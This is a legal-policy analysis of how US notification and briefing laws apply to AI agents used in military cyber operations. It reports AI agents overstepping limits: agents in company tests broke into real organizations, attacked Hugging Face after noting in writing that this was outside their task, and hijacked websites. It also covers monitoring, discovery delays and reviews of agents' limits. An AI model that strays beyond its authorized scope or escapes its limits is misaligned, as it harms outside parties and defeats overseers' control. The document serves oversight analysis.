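Planners would have trouble finding a figure for how often agents stray from their assigned scope. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into a real organization. But METR reports that when the Hugging Face attack took off, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message channel quickly joined it. The setups differed in nearly every respect, and the researchers did not intend either figure as a general estimate. A planner who wanted a low rating could cite only Anthropic's figure.

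A medium rating also wouldn't guarantee that Congress learned about the hospitals. If the Secretary sent a letter on day 5 describing the disabled truck server, he would meet the deadline, but the analyst wouldn't find out about the hospitals until a week later. The section does not require the Secretary to correct or add to a notice.

### When the 48 hours begin

Under the U.S. Code, the 48 hours run from the operation, and the text does not mention discovery. If the agent's whole deployment is the operation, the truck operation ended on day 3 and the notice was due on day 5, a week before anyone knew that the ratings needed to be reviewed.

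A lawyer could argue that the 48 hours should run from discovery, because Congress must have set a deadline it expected people to meet. On this view, Congress imagined operations that officers plan and watch, so the command would know about an operation by the time it ended or very soon after. When the command finds out much later, the sensible course is to still give the Secretary the full 48 hours to write the letter.

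The rest of the statutory section, however, suggests that the main rule's 48 hours run from the operation. After a leak, the 48 hours for the written notice run from when the Secretary tells the committees orally. Congress therefore knew how to start a clock from another event, and did so a few lines after the main rule.

Discovery would also be hard to date. When Hugging Face announced its breach on July 16, OpenAI already had records that could have explained it. The alert came on July 19, and the link to Hugging Face on July 20. The company could be said to have known on any of these dates, depending on whether knowing means having the records, suspecting something or understanding it. In the military, the duty to notify falls on the Secretary. If the clock starts only when he learns of the event, the time it takes for an officer's report to reach him doesn't count. In Canberra, the equivalent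 process took nine days.

Above all, if the deadline runs from discovery, operators have a reason not to look. In the truck example, the analyst's delay doesn't break the rule, because a notice on day 14 is on time. If the log had stayed unread until day 200, a notice then would also be on time. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack would fully comply with such a rule, despite all the earlier warnings.

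Counting from the operation does not require the impossible, because a missed deadline does not normally cancel a duty, and section 395 separately requires the Secretary to give notice "promptly". On day 12 he would still owe the committees a notice as soon as he could produce one, though it would already be seven days late. Nobody would have acted in bad faith, and the section sets no penalty. But any letter that gave the dates would show the committees that the command had gone nine days without reading the log of an agent it had sent to attack a foreign army. They would probably care about that at least as much as about the hospitals.

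A broad definition of "operation" can still undo this. If the commander's whole plan counts as one operation, a notice about the hospitals would not be late as long as he kept the plan open. Under the same definition, OpenAI's announcement on July 21 would have been on time, because the entire security test would have been one operation that ended when responders began shutting it down on July 19.

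### Outside the section or inside it

A Pentagon lawyer would have a good argument that section 395 does not cover the hospital outage. Nearly all the tests in its definition concern decisions that people make before an operation, such as what effect to aim for, how much risk to accept and whether to avoid detection. On this view, Congress wanted to check the judgment of officials who chose to run a serious risk, and no official chose this one. The command aimed at a truck server, rated the risk low in good faith, and had a malfunction. The hospitals and the login company are also not countries or terrorist organizations. The committees can still hear about the outage in the quarterly briefing.

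The best argument on the other side relies on the same definition. Congress included collateral effects, which are effects on things nobody aimed at, in two of the five risk findings. So it expected that an operation with a proper target might hurt someone else, and treated that harm as a reason to tell the committees. The truck operation had a proper target, a foreign army, but it shut hospital staff out of their computers. Whether the harm came from a bomb-damaged cable, a careless operator or an agent's choice of route makes no difference to the people in the hospital or to their government. The 2017 sponsors wanted Congress to hear quickly about events of that kind.

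The second argument, for notice, is stronger when the agent is on a real mission against a country or a listed group. The first treats the login outage as the operation, when the command had approved and released something larger. It also has the unattractive result that the less control a command has over its agent, the less it must tell Congress. But the argument for notice works only if the deployment counts as one operation and the "result in" finding covers actual results. Both readings are sound but contestable. Someone must also make the finding. A Secretary can hardly report operations that had serious collateral effects unless somebody checks whether they did, so a duty to check seems to follow, but Congress did not state one.

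The Secretary could settle any doubt about the risk finding by determining that the matter is "appropriate" for notice, and the text does not prevent him from doing so after the fact.

If an agent escapes from a test, the lawyer's argument holds, because there is no intention to affect anyone outside the practice network under any reading of the section. The Secretary's power does not change this, since it leaves the intent test in place. The argument also holds if an agent ordered only to enter a foreign system and copy files shuts something down on the way. After the incidents of 2026, a commander can foresee that this might happen, but that does not mean the commander intends it. So the law probably covers the rarer, more closely supervised case but not the kind of accident that the companies have reported.

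### How far the companies' experience applies to a military command

The companies' delays in discovery happened during tests, where conditions made it easier for agents to stray and harder to notice when they did. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off safeguards used in their public products. Anthropic's instructions didn't limit where its models could look for the hidden data they had to find, and the company thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept them off the internet. A military order for a real attack would normally name its targets. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasoned in writing that the attack was outside their task, so a clear scope doesn't guarantee that agents will stay within it.

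The scale was also different. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack. The review that uncovered the Medicare break-in covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age. Someone running one agent against one army would have far less to read and would presumably care a great deal about the result. If a cyber command's staff watched an attack as closely as officers watched the Caracas raid, they might learn within minutes that the agent had left its assigned scope.

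Discovery depends on the agent reporting back. The companies ran their agents on computers they controlled and kept long records of each step, so Anthropic could find a January break-in in August. An agent of the kind planned in ECHOTRIBBLE might leave nothing to review, so discovery could take longer than it did for the companies, or never happen. Even good records take time to understand. METR's investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days, and their report still has gaps. A notice written within 48 hours of a comparable event could contain little more than a statement that something had gone wrong.

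OpenAI says a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigators had no mandate to check this estimate. A military command could run a similar system on agents that report continuously, but not on agents that send no reports while inside a sealed network.

The companies also had no 48-hour rule to obey, so their record shows how long operators take without a deadline. A command with a legal duty, a chain of command and officers who can be punished for hiding things might do better. A classified letter to four committees is also less embarrassing than a public announcement. But officers may be reluctant to report a stray agent if Congress might then take away a tool they want to keep, and the companies did not always volunteer the facts either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a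 German-language wiki and other sites, which the company had chosen not to disclose.

Outsiders played a large part in the discoveries that became public. Hugging Face noticed its own breach, announced it and compared notes with OpenAI, which confirmed the link. A foreign army whose supplier had gone offline would have no reason to help Cyber Command work out which American agent was responsible. It might publish what it knew, and the committees could then read about the operation in the foreign press before the Secretary heard of it.

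## The separate 48-hour notice for cyber weapons

If Cyber Command breaks a foreign army's equipment with a computer program, the Secretary of Defense may owe Congress two notices, because cyber weapons have their own rule in section 396 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Under that rule, the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, if a military department (the Army, Navy or Air Force) had approved it for that use under international law. The Secretary must also send the committees, every quarter, the "aggregated results" of the military departments' legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons.

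Federal News Network reported that the House bill of June 2017 covered both the use of cyber weapons and the legal conclusions that permitted it. Congress enacted section 396 together with section 395, and has since changed only section 396's number and one cross-reference. PolicyRisk's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons*, a summary from April 2026, lists the same duties.

Section 396 applies regardless of the target or the level of risk, and it has no exemption for open war. Its only exceptions are for covert action and training exercises, which section 395 also exempts. If Cyber Command used an approved cyber weapon against Iran in March 2026, during a war that the government had acknowledged, section 396 required notice even though section 395 did not.

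### How the military reviews a weapon

In a legal review, a military lawyer decides whether the law would forbid a weapon, preferably before the military buys or builds it. Defense Department Directive 5000.01 requires an authorized attorney to do this for every weapon the Department acquires. Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that reviewers ask whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a category that the law already prohibits. Reviewers may also recommend conditions, such as special training or rules of engagement.

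The best-known legal source for such reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not joined. American reviews are older than the treaty and are based mainly on the Department's own policy.

In the Army, the National Security Law Division reviews weapons on behalf of the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior uniformed lawyer. The Air Force has an equivalent office, which may let the legal staffs of its major commands review cyber capabilities. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), the people requesting a review must describe the capability, its intended use and its expected effects, and provide any test results. The reviewer does not have to decide how a unit may use the capability in a particular operation, but the unit must check that each attack is lawful.

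Congress did not specify how much of the legal reviews the committees should see. A quarterly letter reporting that lawyers had reviewed eleven capabilities and approved ten might satisfy the requirement for "aggregated results". Even that letter could be useful, because the committees could learn about a weapon months before anyone used it. Section 395 never provides such early notice.

Both duties also depend on legal review by a "military department", and Cyber Command is not one. If Cyber Command's own lawyers approved a tool that no service had reviewed, the literal text would require neither the quarterly results nor the 48-hour notice. The services supply Cyber Command's forces, so their lawyers may have reviewed most of what it uses, but section 396 does not require them to.

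### What counts as a cyber weapon

The Defense Department lets each military department decide which cyber capabilities need a legal review, according to Davis's *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*. The Army's rule is Army Regulation 27-53, *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), which replaced a 1979 edition and was still listed as current in a standards catalogue in June 2026. Under the regulation, as quoted by Chesney, a cyber capability needs review if it is "any device or software payload, not including command line interface techniques", intended for a cyberspace attack. A payload is the part of a program that does the damage, and command line techniques are instructions that an operator types into a computer. Military doctrine counts anything that noticeably degrades, disrupts or destroys a system as a cyberspace attack.

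The Army defines a cyber weapon much more narrowly, as a capability "intended to injure or kill personnel, or physically damage or destroy property" through cyber effects.

| | Army, 2019 | Air Force, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Devices and software payloads intended for a cyberspace attack | Devices, programs and scripts intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's information or systems |
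| Typed commands | Excluded | Not mentioned, but a script counts |
| Tools that only gain access | Outside the definition, since they attack nothing | Excluded |
| Is it a weapon? | Only if intended to cause injury or physical damage | No |
| What requires a new review | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Any change that is more than minor |

An Air Force instruction states that cyber capabilities are "neither weapons nor nonlethal weapons", although it requires lawyers to review them in much the same way as weapons. If that label controlled section 396, no Air Force cyber capability would count as a weapon, and the Secretary would never have to report the Air Force's use of one. It is better to treat the label as internal to the Air Force, because Congress wrote section 396 on the assumption that a cyber capability can be a weapon. The Air Force was revising the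 instruction when Davis wrote.

Chesney used the Army's definitions to answer the possible objection that section 395 adds nothing because every sensitive operation uses a cyber weapon and section 396 already covers those operations. He concluded that "a wide swath" of cyberspace attacks involve no weapon in the Army's sense, so many sensitive operations probably do not trigger section 396. His argument is convincing as long as the Pentagon applies the Army's definition, which Congress did not write into the statute.

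Section 396 could plausibly be read more broadly. It covers "the use as a weapon" of a capability, which could depend on what someone does with it rather than on its type, just as a hammer becomes a weapon when someone swings it at a person. *Easier Said than Done* (2014), a law article, similarly proposed assessing how a capability will be used, and especially its primary purpose, because treating every cyber technique as a weapon is impractical. On this reading, deliberately disabling a foreign army's server might count as use as a weapon. But the notice requirement also applies only if a department approved the capability "for such use", and a department that doesn't consider a program a weapon is unlikely to have approved it as one.

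Biller and Schmitt (2019) go further than the Army in the opposite direction. In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, they looked for the characteristic that accepted weapons share and concluded that cyber capabilities "cannot logically" be weapons. A cyber operation might still be a method of warfare, meaning a way of fighting. Their conclusion concerns international law and cannot decide what Congress meant, because section 396 would then cover nothing.

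### One operation with one notice, and one with two

Suppose an Army team working for Cyber Command deletes the software that a foreign army uses to schedule its trucks, and the trucks stay parked for two days while technicians reinstall it. The country is at peace with the United States, and planners rated the risk of political retaliation medium. Section 395 requires a notice because the armed forces intended an effect against a country and accepted a medium risk. The team's payload needed a legal review under the Army's rule, but it was not a cyber weapon because nobody meant to hurt anyone or break anything physical, so Section 396 requires no notice.

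A lawyer for the committees could object that deleting software "destroys property". The Army's phrase is slightly ambiguous, because "physically" might describe only "damage", not "destroy". The word more naturally applies to both verbs, and Chesney's conclusion depends on that reading.

In another operation, the same team attacks the pumps at a naval fuel depot. The Army has approved a payload that makes pumps run too fast until they break. The team releases it at noon on Monday, the pumps break at noon on Wednesday, and the team leaves the network at noon on Friday. Planners rated the risk of retaliation high.

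Section 395 requires a notice by noon on Sunday if the operation ended when the team left. Section 396 also requires a notice, because the team used an approved capability to cause physical damage. That notice is due within 48 hours of the "use". The text does not make clear whether this means the release or the moment the pumps broke, so the deadline could be noon on Wednesday or noon on Friday. A commander who kept his overall plan open for another 90 days could argue that the section 395 deadline had moved, but the section 396 deadline would stay the same because the weapon was still used that week.

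Section 396 is valuable where it applies because its deadline is earlier. The Secretary would still miss that deadline if an agent carried the same payload and reported back a month later.

### An agent that types commands

Now suppose an agent attacks the pumps. It steals an engineer's password, logs in to the control system from an American computer, and types commands that raise the pump speed until the pumps break. The physical result is the same as before, but the agent has sent no payload. It used only command line techniques on the pumps, which the Army excludes, so the Army had nothing to review or approve as a weapon. Section 395 still requires a notice if the operation meets its tests. Neither section would require one if the country and the United States were in acknowledged hostilities.

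The exclusion is fairly reasonable for human operators. A lawyer can examine a payload in advance because its properties are fixed. An operator can combine ordinary commands in too many ways for that, but the lawyers who approve an operation can review the commands he plans to type. An AI agent chooses its commands after that approval, so the lawyers may see only its goal.

Under the Air Force's definition, the answer would be different if the agent saved its commands in a file and ran the file, because a "computer script" needs a review. AI agents routinely do this, and one agent might type some commands directly and put the next ten in a script. Whether the legal review applied would then depend on a choice that has no effect on the pumps.

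A Pentagon lawyer might reply that the agent is the software and that the Army should review it. That is easy to accept when the agent runs on the victim's machines, as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do, but an agent that stays on an American computer is harder to call a "payload". The Army's definition of a cyber weapon also excludes things that only "passively enable" an effect, such as servers that can deliver any payload. That exclusion should not apply to an agent that chooses the target and the commands, because such an agent is hardly passive.

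### An agent that writes its own tool

The agent might instead find that the depot's pumps use an unfamiliar controller and write a new program to break them. This program is a payload designed to cause physical damage. If a soldier had written it, the Army's rule would require a review before anyone used it.

No lawyer has seen the agent's program, however, and section 396 requires a 48-hour notice only for a capability that a military department "has approved". The program also can't appear in the quarterly results, because nobody reviewed it. Read literally, the law requires the military to tell Congress when it uses a weapon that lawyers reviewed but not when it uses one they didn't, which is the reverse of what a legislator would want.

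Congress may have assumed that the military would not use a cyber weapon without approving it first. The Air Force's instruction allows a late review in rare cases but still requires one before any use in military operations, so a drafter in 2017 could have taken approval for granted and used "approved" merely to describe the weapons that the military uses. That is a fair explanation of the gap, but it is difficult to interpret the statute as if the word were absent, and a lawyer who wanted to avoid a notice would not do so.

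Small changes are less of a problem. The Air Force needs no new review for a "minor modification", a change that is necessary to deploy, use, control or recover a tool and that leaves the tool's intended effects the same. If the agent adapts the approved pump program to run on a newer version of the same controller, the approval plausibly still applies, and so does the duty to notify. The approval does not cover a version that the agent rewrites to start a fire.

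The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Following them would not by itself fill the gap, because permission to build or run software is different from a lawyer's approval of it as a weapon under international law.

A department could avoid the problem by approving the agent itself as a weapon, including its ability to write tools. Any use of the agent to break something would then count as using an approved capability. But the lawyers would have to approve the agent without seeing the tools it might later write.

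### Reviewing the agent itself

Of the three questions in a weapons review, the one about indiscriminate weapons is the hardest to answer for an agent. The Air Force asks whether a capability can be "directed against a specific military objective". Reviewers can read the pump program's code and check which controllers it affects. An agent's instructions may name only the depot, but reviewers cannot predict each step by reading its code, so they depend on tests.

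Tests can establish how often an agent strays from its target. If it stays on target in all of 1,000 independent trials, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it strays in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. That rate may compare well with human operators, but the estimate holds only if the real network resembles the test. The AI companies' agents strayed at very different rates in different tests in 2026, so the conditions probably matter a lot.

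Reviewers also normally leave the choice of target to the unit that uses the weapon. When an agent chooses the target, a lawyer may never check that choice. The lawyer who reviewed the agent would have done so without a specific target in mind, and the unit's lawyer would have approved the mission without knowing which machine the agent would attack.

The best reply is that reviewers can examine the agent together with its limits. McKee and Colclough explain that a review already considers how the military proposes to use a weapon and any restrictions on it. Lawyers might approve an agent for use only in one sealed network, with two approved payloads, no ability to write others, and a shutdown after ten days. They could then assess the worst outcome those limits permit, without having to predict every step. If everything on that network belonged to a foreign navy, the agent could hardly be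 indiscriminate.

This works only if the limits hold, and OpenAI's did not in July. So reviewers would have to test whether the agent can escape its limits, and they should give much less weight to a limit that is only an instruction than to one the agent has no technical means to break. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, particularly by restricting its ability to write a tool for a system nobody expected.

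The same problem can arise again when a system is updated. A symposium in May 2025 discussed an enemy who put tires on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognized them. The remedy was a software update, which soldiers might need within hours. Writing after the symposium, McKee and Colclough asked when retraining a previously approved system calls for a new review, and left the Army to answer. One of their proposals is a single overarching review of the base system, after which legal staff in the theater would review modifications.

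Replacing the AI model inside an agent is a difficult case under the existing rules. An Air Force lawyer might call the replacement minor because the command's goal, and so the "intended effects", are the same. But the Air Force also requires a minor change to be "necessary" to deploy the tool, and a better model rarely is. The Army's test handles the case better because it includes "anticipated effects". If the new model strays more often, or gets past a limit that stopped the old one, reviewers should anticipate different effects even if the intended ones are the same. They cannot know this without repeating the tests, so a sensible rule would require new tests after every change of model, and a new legal opinion if the results differ materially.

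The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, excluded cyber capabilities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. Such a rule in the directive would cover cyber agents only if the update removed the exclusion.

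An update that voids the approval could also remove the duty to notify Congress. If the command replaces the model, skips the new review and sends the agent to break the pumps, a lawyer could argue that the updated agent is not an approved capability and that section 396 therefore requires no notice. The committees could reasonably answer that the section covers a capability that a department "has approved," and that the Army did approve the agent. That answer gets weaker as the agent changes, and after several new models it may be hard to say that the Army ever approved the one that attacked the depot.

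## The quarterly briefings and what they let Congress do

Section 395 would not require notice to Congress if Cyber Command wiped a ransomware gang's servers, cut Iranian communications during an acknowledged war, or hid a dormant program in a port's crane system. Section 396 would require notice only if the operators used an approved cyber weapon. Congress would hear of these operations through the quarterly briefings on cyber operations held under section 484 of title 10. The briefings are older than both notice requirements.

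### What section 484 requires

The U.S. Code requires the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the commander of Cyber Command and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or people they send from their offices, to brief the four defense committees each quarter. The briefing must cover "all offensive and significant defensive military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine cyber activities" from the previous quarter.

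This covers much more than section 395. It applies regardless of who the target was, how risky the operation looked, or whether the country was at war, and it has no exception for covert action or exercises. The operation must come from "the Department of Defense", a wider term than "the armed forces", so it is easier to include a contractor's engineer who releases an AI agent on a colonel's instructions. "Activities" is broad enough to cover the program hidden among the port's cranes, which has had no effect yet.

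The main limit is the word "significant", which Congress did not define and applied only to defensive work. The Army's 17 agent teams search the Department's networks every day, and briefers could reasonably treat nearly all of that work as routine.

Each briefing must include six elements:

1. An update for each regional or functional command on the operations that took place in its area or that it carried out.
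2. An update, again by command, on operations to defend forces, networks and equipment.
3. An update on legal authorities and legal issues, including any presidential directives and delegations since the last briefing.
4. An overview of "critical operational challenges" that major adversaries pose or that forces met during operations.
5. An overview of how ready the Cyber Mission Forces, the teams that the services supply for cyber operations, are to do their jobs.
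6. Anything else the briefers consider appropriate.

The briefers must also provide two documents. One is a classified "placemat", a summary sheet of the kind Pentagon staff put in front of the people they brief, and it covers elements 1, 2, 3 and 5. The other is an unclassified memorandum summarizing the whole briefing. Section 484 does not require anyone to publish the memorandum, and when nearly everything in a briefing is secret, an unclassified summary could be little more than a list of headings.

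### How the briefings grew

Congress created the briefings in a single sentence in January 2013. The U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* (2013) required the Secretary of Defense to brief the two armed services committees every quarter, starting by March 1 of that year. Congress did not specify what a briefing should contain, so a Secretary could have complied with a list of operations or a few anecdotes.

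In December 2017, in the same act that created the 48-hour notices, Congress added the two appropriations committees to the audience for the quarterly briefings and listed four elements that each briefing must include. Until then, no law had required the Pentagon to brief the committees that fund cyber operations. The amendment suggests that Congress also wanted a consistent account, with a separate update for each command and an overview of the legal basis, but it doesn't necessarily show that earlier briefings had left these out.

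The 2018 defense act did not amend section 484, but two of its provisions refer to it. Section 394 requires the briefings to cover clandestine operations. The provision on responding to Russia, China, North Korea and Iran requires the briefings to cover operations carried out under it, which Chesney attributed to "an excess of caution", since section 484 already covered such operations. He also noticed that Congress had moved the two notice laws into the chapter on cyber matters but left section 484 in a chapter of miscellaneous studies and reports.

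The December 2019 amendment added the readiness overview, which requires numbers as well as judgments. It also requires a measure "common to all military departments", which suggests that the services had been grading their cyber teams in different ways. Congress gave the services 180 days before the change took effect. In 2025, Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, was still asking to take over more of the training because the services' separate programs had produced inconsistent standards, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Worried by CYBERCOM Firings, Lawmakers Dig Into Hiring Challenges*.

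The January 2021 amendment rewrote the whole section. It replaced "the Secretary of Defense" with the three named officials, and it added the words on clandestine activities, the element on operational challenges, the mention of directives and delegations, and the two documents. It also dropped the requirement that each command's update include hostile cyber activity directed at that command. That requirement appears in a superseded copy of the U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings*.

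The Pentagon's record on a different reporting duty may help explain why Congress named the officials. The House Armed Services Committee complained in *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2019) that uncertainty over which office had to send notices about special operations troops had led to "inconsistent, or lack of, notifications". For instance, the defense committees never received notice of the reprimands that followed the investigation into a 2017 incident in Niger. Reporting can lapse in this way without anyone deciding to hide anything.

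The documents probably met a simpler need, because staff who have heard an hour of classified detail and have nothing in writing will find it hard to compare one quarter with the next.

The August 2025 printing of the Code shows no amendment to section 484 after 2021. The summary of provisions in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, lists none that would amend it.

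### How long the committees wait

Congress is briefed on an operation from the first day of a quarter only after that quarter ends, 90 to 92 days later at the earliest. Section 484 sets no deadline for scheduling the briefing after that. A briefing on the last day of the following quarter would still meet the requirement of one a quarter, and the operation would by then be 180 to 183 days old. An operation on the last day of a quarter might be briefed the next morning or three months later.

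Congress had the Pentagon brief it monthly on counterterrorism until December 2024, when it made those briefings quarterly, like the cyber briefings.

Late discovery causes a worse problem than scheduling, because each briefing covers only the quarter just ended. Suppose a military agent strayed on June 19 and nobody noticed until August 12, the same interval as in OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The July briefing covers April through June, but the briefers don't yet know about the event. The October briefing covers July through September, so the event falls outside its period. On the best reading, the briefers still owe the committees an account, since the July briefing had to cover "all" offensive operations and did not. But section 484 does not provide for corrections, and an officer who reads it literally could give both briefings without mentioning the event.

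### What no element asks for

Section 484 does not require briefers to report how much of the work AI agents did, whether an operation departed from its plan, what went wrong, or who else was affected. In the earlier example of the truck server, an agent on its way to a foreign army's server shut down a login service, and hospital staff could not sign in for a day. A briefer could tell the committees only that Cyber Command had "disabled a logistics server belonging to a foreign army". That statement would be true and would arguably satisfy the first element, which requires an update that "describes the operations" but sets no level of detail.

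Other elements come closer to what is missing:

| What a member might ask | Closest element | How a briefer could leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| How much did agents do? | Readiness | It concerns the forces' ability to operate, so an agent could count as equipment without anyone reporting what it did |
| Did the operation depart from its plan? | Operational challenges | The command recovered, so the challenge was not "critical" |
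| What went wrong? | Operational challenges | The staff had already fixed it |
| Who else was affected? | Authorities and legal issues | The lawyers saw no legal issue in it |

The element on operational challenges is the most promising for learning about an agent that ignores its limits, because that is a challenge that forces "encountered in operational activities". The only obstacle is that the challenge must be "critical". But this is one of the two elements that the classified placemat need not summarize. If a briefer mentioned a stray agent aloud, the only document certain to record it would be the unclassified memorandum, which could hardly describe it.

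The committees may also learn something about AI agents from the third element. In June 2026 the President signed a memorandum on military AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it orders agencies to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum is a presidential directive, so if it bears on cyber operations, the next briefing should have covered it. The committees would then learn what rules apply to agents, but not what the agents did. An army's own decision to let an agent work unsupervised fits the third element less easily, because the text refers to delegations "received". That word suggests authority that passes from the President or the Secretary to a commander, and a commander does not receive authority by passing a task to software.

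The sixth element lets the briefers cover anything they choose. Members can also ask questions, and an officer would find it hard to refuse to answer in a classified room. So the gaps matter most when nobody in the room knows there is something to ask about.

### The fight over NSPM-13

The best public evidence of what the briefings achieved comes from a dispute over National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), the classified 2018 directive that allows the President to delegate approval of cyber operations to the Secretary. Lawfare's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* cites a member of the Joint Staff, who explained that whoever held such a delegation could make decisions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council. The White House confirmed in September 2018 that the directive existed, but did not show it to Congress.

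On February 28, 2019, the four House sponsors of the original notice bill, two from each party, wrote to the President to ask for it. They said the delay "limits our ability to make informed decisions" on that year's defense act, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. By July they still did not have it. Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019) reported that James Langevin, who by then chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, complained publicly that the administration had not briefed Congress on how the military was using its expanded authority.

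By then, section 484 had for a year and a half required every briefing to include an overview of "authorities and legal issues". The briefers may have described operations without explaining who approved them, or explained it in too little detail, or Langevin may have mainly meant the directive itself. His complaint shows that the briefings had not given the member best placed to use them what he thought he needed, though it does not prove that anyone skipped a briefing.

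According to Input's *The White House is broadening the country's use of cyber weaponry*, a senior official maintained that the administration had made the rules available and that "No one took us up on it". The official gave no details of the offer. CyberScoop's *Congressional pressure builds for White House to share classified cyber authorizations* reported that House members of both parties added a demand for the document to the defense bill by voice vote and without debate.

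The President signed the act on December 20, 2019. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy*, a House aide said the act would "remove any claim" that the law did not require the White House to share the directive. Input reported that the committees were to have access within 30 days. If the 30 days ran from the signing, access was due by January 19, 2020. News that lawmakers had read the directive did not come until mid-March.

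Meanwhile, the President had issued a signing statement objecting that several provisions, including one that required a report on military cyber operations, covered information that "may be protected by executive privilege". The quoted words only reserve an objection for later, although Inside Cybersecurity's *Trump raises 'constitutional concerns' over requirement to report on military cyber operations* took the statement as a claim of the right to withhold the report.

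After reading NSPM-13, Langevin said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", though he was angry about the wait of over 17 months, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020). MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy* reports that members of the Senate Armed Services Committee could read the memo too. Less than a year later, Congress added directives and delegations to the briefings.

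Later presidents have been free to change the directive. The Biden administration began a review in 2022, and Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who had led a congressional commission on cyber policy, wrote to urge the President to keep the directive (WisPolitics, *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*). The Pentagon kept key parts of its authority and the State Department won some concessions, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, but the details are classified. In December 2025 the second Trump administration was planning to re-examine the policy (Nextgov, *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025).

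It is unclear from the reporting whether lawmakers were able to read the Biden revision. The 2021 wording requires briefers to at least tell them about a new directive, but a briefing gives them the Pentagon's summary of the rules, and Langevin changed his mind after reading the rules themselves.

### Do the briefings amount to oversight?

To oversee a secret activity, the committees need, at a minimum, complete information that arrives in time to matter, a way to check it that the briefers do not control, the expertise to understand it, and the power to act on it. The briefings are strongest on the power to act and weakest on independent checking.

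**Timeliness.** A briefing that may come six months after the event cannot help Congress in a crisis. Defenders would answer that members do not wait for it. At a House hearing in 2025, a member recalled that the Cyber Command commander whom the administration had just dismissed "would often brief us" (Rev's *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) met its military witnesses in a secure room on April 28, 2026, before they testified in public.

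This contact may well be worth more than the formal briefings, but it depends on the commander's goodwill. In 2025 the members lost that commander without learning why. The witnesses who appeared before them could not explain the decision because they had not made it.

**Completeness.** General Joshua Rudd, who took over Cyber Command in 2026, told senators that the command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 2,000 a quarter. A three-hour briefing that covered nothing else would allow a little over five seconds for each mission. So briefers must group operations, and whoever groups them decides which ones the members hear about individually.

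Those published counts are nearly all that the public knows about the scale of the work, and they are hard to interpret. Hartman reported "over 6,000 successful operations" for 2024 in Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says*. If missions and successful operations are the same thing, the total grew by a third in a year, but neither officer is known to have defined his term. The counts would mean even less if agents carried out the operations, because the total would depend on whether the command counted each effect or each deployment. Langevin asked in 2020 for measures of success that went "beyond simply the number of operations conducted", but the public figures in 2026 were still counts of operations.

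Critics have also suspected that the Pentagon reads its duties narrowly. Jaffer, of the security firm IronNet, saw new language the House committee proposed in 2019 as an attempt to claim a right to hear about operations that the Pentagon believes it has no legal duty to report (FCW, *House committee pushes for a window into cyberwar*, 2019).

Some operations now fall outside the briefings. In August 2026 the President authorized vetted private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal organizations, as Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains. The Justice and Homeland Security departments approve and oversee this work, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). Section 484 requires a briefing if Cyber Command disables a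 ransomware gang's servers, but not if a company does so under this program, because the Defense Department did not carry out the operation.

All three briefers work for the organization they are describing, and one of them commands the operations. Section 484 gives no inspector general or outside auditor a role in checking the briefers' accounts, and it does not entitle the committees to see an operation's plan or log. Staff can compare the Pentagon's accounts with each other. A risky operation that appears in a briefing but had no 48-hour notice should prompt a question, and the readiness overview has to agree with a separate readiness report. These comparisons could catch carelessness, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake the command has not noticed.

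The critics' case is strongest on the quarterly briefings. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that the secrecy around national security and the opacity of AI compound each other. A secret operation is a black box to outsiders, and an AI system that its own users cannot fully explain is a second one inside it. Applied to these briefings, the argument is that a cleared senator can normally get past the secrecy by asking an officer, but if an AI agent chose the target, the officer may not know why.

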